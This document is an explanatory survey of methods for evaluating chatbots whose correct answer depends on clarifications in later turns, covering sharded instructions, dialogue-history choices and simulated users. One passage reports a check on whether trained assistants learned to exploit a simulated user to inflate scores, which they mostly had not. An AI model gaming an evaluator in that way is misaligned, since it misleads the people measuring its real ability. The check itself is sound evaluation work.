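# Evaluating conversational AI when the answer depends on earlier turns: clarification, ambiguity and the scoring of final outputs

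## When the right answer depends on earlier turns

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language using large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers evaluate these systems by giving them requests and scoring the replies against some standard. Most tests of language models have taken the simplest form, with one complete request and one reply. But users often describe only part of what they want, look at the reply, and add the rest over the next few messages, so the correct output isn't determined until partway through the conversation.

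### Terms, and an example

A turn is one message from the user or the assistant. A numbered turn, however, covers a user message and the reply to it, so turn 1 is the user's opening message and the first reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, counts turns the same way. The dialogue history is everything before the current message. The software around the model sends this history with each new message, so in principle the model has access to every earlier detail when it replies.

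Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to a company's records for "sales in the first quarter". The records show 40,000 for the calendar quarter, January to March, and 55,000 for the first quarter of the company's fiscal year, which doesn't start in January. In their next message, the user writes "fiscal".

The opening request is ambiguous because it has two reasonable readings that call for different outputs. It is also underspecified because it lacks a detail needed to produce the right output. The two problems often occur together, and many researchers use "underspecified" for both, but a request to book a table for Friday has only one reading and still lacks a time. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, define underspecification through probability. The user has a goal $\theta$, which the system cannot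 observe, and writes a query $q$. The query is underspecified when $\Pr(\theta \mid q)$ does not put all the probability on a single goal. After "sales in the first quarter", the probability is split between two goals, and "fiscal" moves all of it to one. Only the user knows $\theta$, so annotators have to guess it, and Herlihy and colleagues concede that reasonable annotators may disagree about which requests are underspecified.

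*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a question is ambiguous when its valid answers cannot all be true under one interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict. "Where is the Colosseum?" has several valid answers but is unambiguous, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. Relabelling a standard set of ambiguous questions this way showed that 206 questions flagged by earlier methods were unambiguous. The sales request is ambiguous by this test, since one quarter cannot have sales of both 40,000 and 55,000.

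A clarification is information that settles an ambiguity or supplies a missing detail, whether the system asked for it or the user volunteered it. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) also includes both cases in its definition. The resolved request is the user's request with every clarification taken into account. Here, the resolved request is for sales in the first quarter of the fiscal year, and the answer is 55,000.

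It can be hard to decide when a request contains enough information to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) presents 423 conversations that reveal a task one constraint at a time. Each point in a conversation is labelled "underspecified" until a fixed set of necessary constraints has appeared, and "answerable" from then on. Human annotators who audited the first version found that the necessary sets included constraints that only confirmed what anyone would have assumed by default. These constraints were part of the full task description, but a system could answer without them.

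### What an evaluator can check

An evaluator of the sales conversation can check whether the system noticed the ambiguity, whether it asked a useful question, and whether the final figure is right. A system can pass some of these checks and fail others. One assistant asks "calendar or fiscal?", is told "fiscal" and reports 55,000, which passes all three. Another reports 40,000 straight away and switches to 55,000 when the user objects, so its final figure is correct but there is no sign that it noticed the ambiguity. A third asks which currency to use, which leaves the quarter as unclear as before. A fourth reports both figures, each labelled, which shows that it noticed the ambiguity even though it asked nothing. A fifth asks the right question, is told "fiscal" and reports 40,000 anyway.

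*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) first asked models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, then gave them the question on its own. The models often recognised the ambiguity when asked about it, but they rarely asked for clarification without being prompted.

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, examined what happens after a model decides to ask a clarifying question. They trained two small models on PACIFIC, a set of multi-turn questions about company finances. After training, the models correctly chose to ask on 68% and 71% of ambiguous turns, up from near zero. In those cases, the final answer was right only 28% and 18% of the time. Su and Healey attribute the gap mainly to trouble interpreting the user's reply. They acknowledge that some of it may arise a step earlier, because a model can rightly decide to ask and then ask about the wrong thing. Their simulated user,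 a language model, answers such a question only with "irrelevant", so the low accuracy figures reflect both useless questions and misused answers.

Either the system or the scorer can ignore earlier turns. The system does so when "fiscal" is in the dialogue history and the assistant still reports 40,000. The scorer does so when the answer key covers only the opening message and lists 40,000, in which case the scorer marks a correct 55,000 wrong. If the key comes from the resolved request but the scorer reads only the last reply, the user's clarification counts, because the expected 55,000 incorporates it, but the assistant's earlier behavior does not. The assistant gets the same mark whether it asked for clarification or stated 40,000 as fact and waited for a correction. An assistant that always assumed the fiscal year and disregarded everything the user added would also get full marks.

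Scorers who lack the context also agree with each other less. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had people and language models compare pairs of answers to underspecified requests, with and without invented background. For "Is coffee good for you?" the background might be that the user has hypertension. Adding background raised agreement among the language-model raters by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points and among people by about 3 to 5, and could change which of two models ranked higher.

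### Episodic conversations

Some long conversations don't pose this problem. If the user had asked for calendar first-quarter sales and then "and the second quarter?", the follow-up would make no sense without the dialogue history, but each question would have its own correct figure and a grader could mark the two replies separately. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) call such conversations episodic in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, because their turns are related but divide into subtasks that a grader can evaluate in isolation. "Fiscal" changes the right answer to the original question without setting a new task.

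In an arithmetic problem used by Laban and colleagues, a late detail changes the answer. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so he needs three hours. The user then adds that two melt every 15 minutes, which means Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues also gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and asked at each turn for a translation of everything so far. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, GPT-4o scored 40.9 with the document in pieces and 35.9 with all of it at once, and GPT-4o-mini scored 42.1 and 41.7. On six other tasks, mostly ones where later details could alter the whole solution, scores fell sharply when the details arrived in pieces. Laban and colleagues conclude that episodic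 tests overestimate how well models cope with conversation. The translation evidence is thin, covering only two models and one task, and they note that BLEU is poor at catching errors that span sentences. But the result is plausible, because translating sentences seven and eight gives no reason to revise sentence one.

It is not clear how much real conversation is episodic. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) found that 57.0% of user messages extended or built on the earlier task and 12.5% were completely new requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, 40.40% of user messages were new requests and 26.51% were renewed attempts at an earlier request, with feedback. The results differ partly because of labeling, since the WildChat count treats a second translation job on the same theme as new. Extensions also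 vary in how episodic they are. A request for another chapter of a story is close to episodic, but a request for a different narrator means rewriting the whole story.

### How researchers have scored dialogue

The question of what to score is older than language models. In 1997 Marilyn Walker, Diane Litman, Candace Kamm and Alicia Abella proposed PARADISE, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems such as telephone timetable services. They described a task as a table of attributes and values (departure city, arrival city, time) and measured success by how well the values exchanged in the dialogue matched the expected ones, corrected for chance:

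$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

where $P(A)$ is the observed agreement and $P(E)$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. From this they subtracted weighted costs, such as the number of utterances and the number of repairs, and they set the weights by regression against users' satisfaction ratings. In the sales example, PARADISE would reward arriving at "fiscal" and charge for a long route there.

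Later work on task-oriented dialogue, meaning systems that book restaurants or trains, scored systems at each turn of the conversation. The Dialog State Tracking Challenge, first held in 2013, had systems keep a running record of slots, or fields such as area and price range. A common measure, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns at which every slot is correct. If a user asked for somewhere cheap and later said "actually, moderate", the expected record changed, so these tests checked whether a system took in late details. They could do so because someone had listed the possible slots in advance, which nobody can do for an open-ended chatbot.

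Two 2018 datasets, CoQA and QuAC, extended question answering to conversations about a passage of text, where a question like "what did she do next?" depends on an earlier answer. Evaluators scored each reply by its word overlap with human answers. The standard procedure also put human answers to earlier questions into the dialogue history instead of the model's own, so the model's early mistakes could not affect its later answers.

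MT-Bench followed in 2023, testing general chatbots with 80 two-turn prompts. GPT-4 served as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and gave each reply a mark out of ten. One prompt asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The second request needs the first reply but is otherwise fully specified. Laban and colleagues class MT-Bench and most of the benchmarks derived from it as episodic. *MultiChallenge* (Deshpande, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models had near-perfect scores on existing multi-turn benchmarks, while the best of them reached 41.4% on a new set of harder conversations.

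### How often requests are incomplete

Herlihy and colleagues drew 600 English requests at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 labeled more than 23% of them critically underspecified, meaning that an important factor was missing and a good answer was difficult without it. One was a request for places to park near 72nd St. The labels are weak evidence because, on synthetic requests whose missing details the researchers controlled, the same classifier was right 62% of the time and caught only 14% of the critical cases. The missed cases might mean the true share is higher, but the researchers counted a synthetic request as critical whenever it revealed at most one constraint, and GPT-4 may reasonably have found some of those answerable.

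Other counts vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 3,580 requests from five test collections, and it labelled 18.27% incomplete and only 1.87% ambiguous. But when they asked three models whether each request needed further context, all three agreed that 1,881 did, more than half. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports that over 75% of 500 WildChat questions were underspecified, but it used only questions of 15 to 100 characters and counted any that lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. Factual test questions should have one answer each, but *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) reports that between 15.9% and 53.4% were underspecified, depending on which of four datasets they came from. Language models did the labelling in all of these counts. Probably around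 a fifth of requests lack something essential and many more would get a better answer with one more detail, while strict double meanings like "first quarter" seem rare.

Requests to coding agents, which edit and run software on a user's behalf, are sparser still. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening prompts from real sessions and found that 88% gave little or nothing beyond a problem statement, compared with 7% of the problems in two standard benchmarks. An agent can often find the missing facts in the code, so a sparse request is not necessarily underspecified. When Kim and colleagues cut benchmark problems down to match real prompts, success rates fell by an average of only 6.4 percentage points, so most of what they removed was recoverable or unnecessary.

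*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines which details people leave out of their queries. The study logged three junior researchers using a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report. In 176 of 203 cases where someone reworded a query, the final version contained information missing from the first. The most common addition (45%) was scope, such as the time period, which is what "fiscal" supplies. Because the study covered only reworded queries, the figures describe what people leave out but not how often they do so.

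Users mostly fill these gaps unprompted. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), about a fifth of follow-up messages added a new dimension to the request, and in a quarter to a third of the conversations where the analysis detected any dimensions, no single message contained them all. Shaikh and colleagues found that assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns in WildChat and Bing Chat logs, while users clarified in 6% of theirs and corrected a misunderstanding in 18%. Where a person played the assistant, users made such corrections in only 3%. Those logs come from older models, but *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in newer coding sessions still rarely stopped to ask, while users pushed back in 45.7% of turns. In a study by Anthropic, 13% of the occasions when the company's coding agent paused itself were to clarify vague or incomplete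 requests, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

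## Turning a complete task into a conversation

Chat logs show that users often give details late, but a log rarely comes with a correct answer to score against, because only the user knew what they wanted. Most researchers therefore start with an item from an existing benchmark, which already has a complete request and its answer, and split the request into pieces that a simulated user can deliver over several turns. Together the pieces make the same request, so the original answer still applies.

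### Splitting an instruction into shards

Laban and colleagues call the pieces shards. Their worked example is the snowball problem, which comes from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The original gives all the facts at once and asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. The sharded version has five pieces, roughly as follows:

1. "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"
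2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in all.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

Together these amount to the original problem, and the answer is still five hours. The sister is there only because the original mentions her.

The formal definition starts from a query $q$ with a correct output $Y_q^*$ and breaks it down into

$$I(q) = [\mathcal{I}, (c_1, \ldots, c_m)]$$

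where $\mathcal{I}$ is the main intent (how long will it take?) and the $c_i$ are the clarifications that someone needs in order to work out $Y_q^*$. A sharded instruction $q' = [s_1, \ldots, s_k]$ must carry the same content, so that $I(q') = I(q)$. Laban and colleagues list five properties of a valid one:

1. It preserves information, so nothing necessary for the task goes missing.
2. The first shard states the overall goal.
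3. The other shards make sense in any order.
4. Each shard introduces a single piece of information, which makes the number of shards as large as possible.
5. The wording stays close to the original, without simplifying or interpreting it.

The first property lets researchers keep the old answer key. The third matters because the simulated user picks the next shard to suit the conversation, for instance to answer a question from the assistant. Because of the second and fourth, this user always opens with a clear goal and never mentions two facts at once, which Laban and colleagues concede can seem unrealistic and even adversarial. In the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, they describe merging and splitting shards by hand until each was something a person might plausibly say in one message.

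Their own examples don't all meet the definition. One instruction is to play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. Its sharded version starts by asking for a 35-minute playlist, a total the original doesn't state, and ends by saying that this "leaves 15 minutes" for Maroon 5, which sounds odd unless the 20 minutes of Taylor Swift have already been mentioned. The correct output doesn't change, so the harm is small, but natural conversation depends on order, which the third property rules out.

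The production process has four steps, of which the first three are automatic. GPT-4o divides the instruction into segments that don't overlap, and the process discards any instruction that yields fewer than three. GPT-4o then rewrites each segment as a conversational message that stands on its own, and moves the goal to the front. The third step is a trial. A model attempts the original instruction ten times, the shards as a single list ten times, and the list with every shard after the first in random order another ten times. With $\overline{P}$ as the average score, an instruction survives only if

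$$\overline{P}_{\text{CONCAT}} \geq 0.8\,\overline{P}_{\text{FULL}} \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{P}_{\text{SHUFFLE-CONCAT}} \geq 0.8\,\overline{P}_{\text{FULL}}.$$

A bigger drop suggests that the sharding lost information or that some shard depends on its position. In the last step, two of the researchers reviewed every surviving instruction and edited, added or removed shards where necessary. Preparing 100 instructions took about three hours of manual work.

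This produced 600 sharded instructions across six tasks, with 90 to 120 in each. Four of the tasks have answers that are either right or wrong: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, and solving arithmetic problems. The other two are captioning a table and summarising about twenty documents with citations, and their outputs are scored from 0 to 100. The summary task is an odd fit because the user states the whole question at the start and the later shards are batches of documents. It tests whether a model can keep revising a summary, which isn't quite the same as taking in a clarification.

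### FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED

Laban and colleagues give models the same task in several ways. FULL is the original instruction in one message. CONCAT is also one message, but it lists the shards as bullet points and tells the model to take all of them into account. SHARDED reveals at most one shard per turn, and the model replies each time without being told that more is coming.

The gap between FULL and CONCAT measures how much rewording the instruction lowers scores, including through any lost information, and the gap between CONCAT and SHARDED measures how much spreading the content over several turns lowers them. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores across 15 models, so the rewording seems to have done little harm, though the figure was between 86% and 92% for the smaller models. The scores are close partly because the trial step had already removed instructions that produced much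 lower scores as listed shards than in their original form.

The gap between CONCAT and SHARDED combines several effects. In a SHARDED conversation, the details are spread across separate messages, the model has to reply before it has them all, and it then reads its own earlier replies as part of the conversation. Two more conditions help to separate these effects. In RECAP, the user ends a SHARDED conversation with a message that restates every shard, so any remaining loss can't come from the model failing to find a detail far back in the history. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier shards each time they add a new one.

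This design needs a score for the final output, which open-ended requests often lack. *TurnWise* (2026) instead compares replies in pairs. In one of its two settings, it compares a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single prompt. If the conversation reply wins less than 50% of the time, the conversation made the model's replies worse, however good the model was to begin with.

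*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticizes sharding for simulating passive users, who don't correct a model's wrong assumptions. If the assistant guesses early on that Jay needs 100 snowballs, the simulated user just reveals another shard, and may not mention the correct figure, 60, until several turns later. Sharding also can't test how a model responds when users change their minds, because everything the simulated user says stays true throughout the conversation.

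### Deleted values and ambiguous questions

An easier method is to delete one value from a complete item. SUM, a set of mathematics problems, pairs each answerable problem with a version that a small edit has made unanswerable. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use software tools, similarly deletes values from some requests. Since the rest of the item stays the same, any difference in a model's behaviour must come from the edit.

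Pairing also removes clues in the wording. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports how well a simple classifier could separate answerable from unanswerable questions using only their words, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.24 on SUM. It scored 0.94 on two collections whose unanswerable questions came from a different source than the answerable ones, so a model could do well there by recognising a style of question.

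Deleting information from a problem doesn't always make it unsolvable. The snowball problem can't be solved without the 60, but without the melting it is still a complete problem with an answer of three hours, and few readers would think to ask for more information. Someone therefore has to check each edited item. Deletion is a good test of whether a system notices that something is missing. Testing whether it can use the missing value requires another turn that supplies it, and then the original answer key applies again.

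Naturally ambiguous questions need no editing, because their writers didn't notice the second reading. AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset, took questions people had typed into Google, and its annotators wrote out the different readings of each one with their answers. An evaluator can pick one reading as what the user meant, reveal it in a later turn, and score against the matching answer. But the choice is arbitrary, since nobody knows what the original user meant, and an assistant that guesses the most common reading will sometimes be right by luck. The answer key also lacks any reading the annotators missed.

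### Requests that change midway

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulate users who change their minds. In slightly simplified notation, they describe what the user wants at turn $t$ as

$$W_t = (f_t, D_t, R_t, y_t)$$

where $f_t$ is the task (find a restaurant), $D_t$ holds its details (New York, vegan), $R_t$ holds the details that the user has revealed so far, and $y_t$ is the correct answer. The user can do three things. A reveal adds to $R_t$ and leaves the rest alone, as in sharding. A revision changes a detail that the user has already given, so that New York becomes Brooklyn. A switch changes $f_t$, for example from finding a restaurant to booking it, and carries over some of the details.

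Revisions and switches change the correct answer, and no dataset has answers for all the intermediate versions. Tack and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the original benchmark item, which they treat as what the user wants at the last turn. A language model then writes the earlier turns. For a revision, it makes up a different value for some detail, which the user later corrects to the original one. For a switch, it makes up an earlier task that shares details with the original and leads naturally into it, and repeating this step gives a longer chain. In the snowball problem, the user could begin by saying that Jay makes 30 an hour and later correct this to 20, and the final answer would still be five hours.

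A scheduler spreads the changes over the conversation under a few rules. The first turn must contain a task and at least one detail. An invented value must appear in an earlier turn than its correction. The user can't switch tasks until the current one is complete, and every original detail must have appeared by the last turn. Each message is written from a template and contains only the latest change, with a lead-in such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", so a model can't answer from the last message alone. The main experiment used each type of change twice, for up to seven turns, on 450 items from benchmarks in arithmetic, database queries, web search and software engineering.

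These conversations test whether a model can drop a detail that is out of date. They can also run to any length, whereas a sharded instruction is limited by its number of shards. The main drawback is that only the final answer can be checked exactly. Tack and colleagues say they accepted this deliberately to gain scale, and argue that the effect of the earlier turns shows up in the final outcome. That is only partly true, because a model that answers the third turn badly and then recovers gets a full score. The simulated users are also more orderly than real ones, who may correct one detail while asking for something else.

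### Irrelevant turns

The detail that determines the answer can also be buried in unrelated chat, as in the 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns in *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026). In one, the user complains in the second turn about cat hair on the couch. After about forty turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten long-blooming flowers for the home and suggests lilies. Lilies are lethal to cats, so a correct list must leave them out, along with tulips, hyacinths and other species toxic to cats.

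Ye and colleagues keep the answer fixed by adding irrelevant turns last. They first write a conversation containing only the relevant turns and the final question, then settle the correct answer and the scoring items. They then insert from five to more than 40 irrelevant turns, and an audit checks that none of these changes the answer or gives it away. In a task about livestreaming, for example, the answer depends on an early remark that the user is in seventh grade, so the audit would reject any inserted turn implying that the user is an adult.

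This construction tests memory and attention. It doesn't test whether a model asks for clarification when it should, because by the last turn the conversation always determines a single answer. Ye and colleagues kept 209 of 1,340 candidate tasks, selecting partly for difficulty and for how well a task separated strong models from weak ones. In the category that tests what a word like "it" refers to, they kept 35 of 700. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would fail in ordinary conversation.

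### Marking when there is enough information

A test of whether the assistant should have asked a question or answered must establish when the user had said enough, unlike a test that scores only the last answer. The accuracy of the labels in *Knowing When Not to Answer* therefore depends on the accuracy of the sets of necessary constraints used to produce them.

The researchers began with 504 generated conversations about arithmetic problems, small Python functions and data records that the model had to turn into sentences. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user gives all the necessary information before the last turn, so that a system can't assume the last turn is the one that matters. Eight annotators then checked the labels, giving 728 verdicts. They flagged 26.6% of the arithmetic items and 23.0% of the programming items, but only 0.4% of the data records, presumably because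 every field in a record has to appear in the sentence. The flags were concentrated on the constraints, mentioned earlier, that confirm a default. These constraints kept the label at "underspecified" for too long.

To repair the sets, the researchers used a language model from a different family than the one that generated the conversations. They fixed its rules beforehand, and it could remove constraints from a set but not add any. They also dropped 81 conversations, leaving 423. In 58 of the dropped conversations, the arithmetic question came last, so the earlier turns were unanswerable only because the user hadn't asked anything yet. Another 19 had flags that the repair couldn't explain, and four produced conflicts during the repair. The annotators were the paper's authors, so the audit was useful for finding defects but wasn't independent.

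A harder problem is that the labels do not distinguish premature answers from reasonable answers to the question as it stood. In one conversation, a user has made six trays of 12 muffins and sells them for $2 each, and the model works out that they will raise $144. The label is still "underspecified" because the user has yet to mention donating a quarter of the muffins, which lowers the answer to $108. Answering without knowing the price of a muffin would be a mistake, but here the model had everything it appeared to need, since nothing had hinted at a donation. Likewise, "three hours" is a good answer about Jay until the user brings up melting. Any measure of premature answers that relies on these labels will treat such answers as premature too.

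### Whose replies fill the history

By the third user message, the dialogue history contains two assistant replies, and the evaluator must decide where they come from. They can be reference replies, written in advance and the same for every model, or the model's own replies. Evaluations on CoQA and QuAC, the question-answering datasets described earlier, normally used reference replies.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, checked how using reference history affected rankings on QuAC. People held 1,446 conversations with four systems and judged the answers. With reference history, the GraphFlow system had scored 64.9 for word overlap with the human answers, ahead of 63.2 for a simpler system based on the language model BERT. The human judges reversed the order, rating 82.6% of the BERT system's answers correct and 81.0% of GraphFlow's.

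Li and colleagues also reran the original questions, changing only the history so that it contained each system's own answers, and the BERT system again came out ahead, by 54.6 to 49.6. The reversal therefore can't be explained only by people asking a machine different questions from those in the dataset. It does depend on questions that the passage can't answer, since GraphFlow stayed ahead under every method when Li and colleagues counted only answerable ones.

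Using a model's own replies creates another problem, because the later questions were written to follow the reference replies. One conversation asks for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb and then "How did it fare?" If the system fails to name a song, "it" refers to nothing. In a sample of 100 conversations, 23% of the questions became invalid in this way or a similar one, and for about a sixth of those the correct answer had changed. Li and colleagues wrote a program that finds questions whose pronouns have lost their meaning and puts the names back in. It had a precision and recall of 72%, so it missed more than a quarter of the broken questions.

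Shards largely avoid this because each one, such as "He wants 60 in all", makes sense whatever the assistant said before it. Laban and colleagues could therefore put models' own replies in the history without making the conversation incoherent. Tack and colleagues and *Knowing When Not to Answer* also used models' own replies, but *Knowing When Not to Answer* limited them to 384 tokens (words or word fragments), which cut off between 17% and 63% of them, depending on the model.

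Other recent benchmarks handle earlier turns differently, sometimes within the same test. Ye and colleagues use models' own replies in four of their six categories. The other two test whether a model can pick out the right objects or work out what "it" refers to, and there they fix the earlier replies so that every model sees the same context. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, evaluate tool use by splitting most multi-turn conversations into one record per turn and comparing each model's command with a reference command, so an early mistake can't carry over. For the multi-turn items of the Berkeley leaderboard, they instead run the commands in a simulated environment and check its state at the end of the turn. *MultiVerse* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images, uses reference history by default to keep the comparison fair. It also reports results with models'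 own replies, since the style of the reference text may suit some models better than others.

A model's own earlier replies can help or hurt its later answers. *OmniAssistBench* (2026) replaced the earlier replies of models that process video and audio with correct answers, which did not always clearly improve their results. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) edited models' earlier replies and found that later results changed, but the effect depended on the task and the model. Ye and colleagues found that keeping the assistant's replies helped models remember a passing detail like the cat, whereas removing them reduced errors in tasks where the user kept revising prices and other figures.

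When a request depends on a clarification, a history containing the model's own replies is a better test than a reference history. For example, a user asks for sales in the first quarter and then writes "fiscal". In a reference history, the assistant would probably ask "calendar or fiscal?" in turn 1, which many models would not have done. If the history contains the model's own replies, a model that reported 40,000 straight away still has that figure in its history in turn 2 and has to discard it. A reference history is still useful for checking whether a model can apply "fiscal" when the earlier turns contain no mistake.

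## Who plays the user

When the conversation history includes the model's own replies, someone has to respond to them. People are the most realistic choice, but they cost money and never hold the same conversation twice, so most evaluators use a simulated user, either a fixed script or a language model with instructions. The most important difference between simulated users is how they respond when the system asks a question.

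### What happens when the system asks

When the user's messages are a fixed script written before the test, the next message is the same whatever the system has just written. The Berkeley leaderboard uses a script like this, so a model that asks a question gets no answer to it. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses conversations written in advance, 6,120 of them generated by language models. The user's replies in them are precise, vague, off topic, self-contradictory, factually wrong or a refusal to say more. The model being tested reads a conversation up to some point and chooses between asking and answering, and its score is how often its choice matches the reference. Its own question gets no reply, because the user is replying to a question that another model wrote earlier. This makes it easy to include awkward users ("It's urgent. No rush actually.") and gives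 every model the same conversation, but it can't show whether a model would have asked anything useful.

A gated simulator releases the missing fact only if the system has identified the right gap. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built one in *ODUTQA-MDC* for questions about Chinese property and land-auction records. Their program stores the correct value for every gap they introduced. If a question leaves out the city, the system has to submit a label marking the city as missing. When the label matches the stored one, the program puts the city's name into a template sentence, and a language model rewrites it in a more conversational style. If the rewrite drops the name, the program tries again, and after a fixed number of failures it sends the original sentence. When the label doesn't match, the simulator gives the system no information. Because the simulator checks only the label, the wording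 of the system's question doesn't affect the reply.

Laban and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini play the user. It sees all the shards of the request and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best as the next message, and rewords it to suit the conversation. The simulated user can say 60 if the assistant asks how many snowballs Jay needs, but it reveals another shard even if the assistant asks nothing.

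In *DiscoBench*, a test of agents that search the web, the simulated user can only give hints. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026, *When Search Agents Should Ask*) start from questions that take several searches to answer and make some of the steps ambiguous. One question refers to an award-winning game by the studio Pathea, which has two such games. The simulated user gets one clue for the current step and a list of strings it must never include in a reply, so it can't name the game. If the agent asks which game the user means, the user says the game won a particular bronze prize, and the agent has to search again to identify it. If the agent asks about something else, the user replies, "That is not the point I need to clarify."

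The table shows roughly what each kind of user would do in the earlier sales example, where the user means the fiscal quarter.

| Simulated user | System asks "Calendar or fiscal?" | System asks "Which currency?" | System reports 40,000 and asks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Sends the next scripted message | Sends the next scripted message | Sends the next scripted message |
| Gated | "Fiscal" | Reveals nothing | Reveals nothing |
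| Language model with all the shards | "Fiscal" | "Fiscal" | "Fiscal" |
| Hints only | "The year that starts in July" | Declines to clarify | "Wrong", and the conversation ends |

### How the disclosure rule changes the score

If the user says "fiscal" whatever the assistant does, an assistant that asks about currency, or asks nothing, ends up with the same information as one that asks about the quarter, so poor questions go unnoticed. That is reasonable in the experiments of Laban and colleagues, which test whether a model can use details that arrive late, but their scores are weak evidence of how well a model asks questions.

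An experiment on image requests shows the effect of a stricter rule, under which the simulated user is told to answer only what the assistant asks. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed between one and 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, asked one question per missing detail and then wrote a full description. The simulated user was another language model that had the original description. The assistant recovered 14.8% of the missing details by guessing without questions, and 27.7% with questions. After training that rewarded it for recovering details, it recovered 78.2% with questions but only 13.6% without them, so the improvement came from asking better questions. If the user had volunteered one missing detail per turn, both versions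 would have received every detail, and the difference between them would have mostly disappeared.

How long the user keeps answering matters too. Pranav M R and colleagues also built an impatient user, who answers $p$ questions out of a budget of $B$ and then stops, with

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}, \qquad b \in \{1, \ldots, B\}.$$

The exponent makes the impatient user more likely to stop late than early, and on average this user answers about two thirds of the questions. The same trained assistant recovered 69.1% of the details with the impatient user, nine percentage points fewer than with the patient one.

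A simulator can also withhold too much, so that a good question gets no useful answer. Pranav M R and colleagues told their simulator to deflect open-ended questions, although a person asked "Is there anything else about the background?" might well mention the tree and the blue sky. The gate in *ODUTQA-MDC* could be stricter still. Its labels distinguish a missing city from a misspelled one. If the match has to be exact, a system that picked the wrong label would get no reply, whereas a person would just name the city.

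In *DiscoBench*, Tao and colleagues compared nine models on 146 ambiguous steps. Models got through a step 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked the user, 56.5% when they guessed after three searches or fewer, and 51.9% when they guessed after more than three. But the researchers kept only ambiguities that a single clue could resolve, and their simulated user always has that clue. A real person who half remembers a game might not know which prize it won. The models also chose when to ask, so the steps where they asked may have differed from the steps where they guessed. Asking probably does help, but it would help less with real people.

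### How often simulators go wrong

A simulated user can fail to follow its instructions, and several teams have measured how often. Laban and colleagues checked by hand 200 conversations from the four tasks in which a language model plays the user. The simulated user revealed exactly one shard in 96.0% of its messages, and 98.4% of its messages fitted the conversation. The models that classify the assistant's replies and extract its answers also made mistakes. Overall, Laban and colleagues reported errors in under 5% of the conversations and errors that disadvantaged the assistant in under 2%, far too few to explain the losses they measured.

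Pranav M R and colleagues had a language model check 667 of the simulated user's answers to each of two assistants, one trained with the patient user and one with the impatient user, to see whether the assistants had learned to exploit the simulator, for instance by asking broad questions that brought out several details at once. Only 1% of the details the simulated user revealed to the first assistant, and 3% of those it revealed to the second, were ones the assistant hadn't asked about. The user was less reliable about giving one detail at a time. Its answers contained 1.06 hidden details on average for the first assistant and 0.74 for the second, but 31% and 20% of them contained two or more. The researchers conclude that the assistants mostly earned their scores by asking. That seems fair, although most of the revealed details came from questions that named a topic, not the specific property.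 The same model also played the user and checked the answers, so it may have missed some of the user's mistakes.

Error rates are much higher in some customer-service tests. τ-bench, released in 2024, has an agent handle airline bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer while following company policy, and then checks the resulting database. For its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), two annotators read each conversation and found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of retail, 47% of airline and 16% of telephone-support conversations. Critical errors, which made the task impossible for the agent, occurred in 12%, 13% and 6% respectively. A later extension, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), found critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. In the Japanese version, *J-tau* (2026), a language model did the checking. It flagged errors in 62.8% of conversations, and critical ones in 23.9%, when one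 agent was paired with the simulated customer that the team went on to use.

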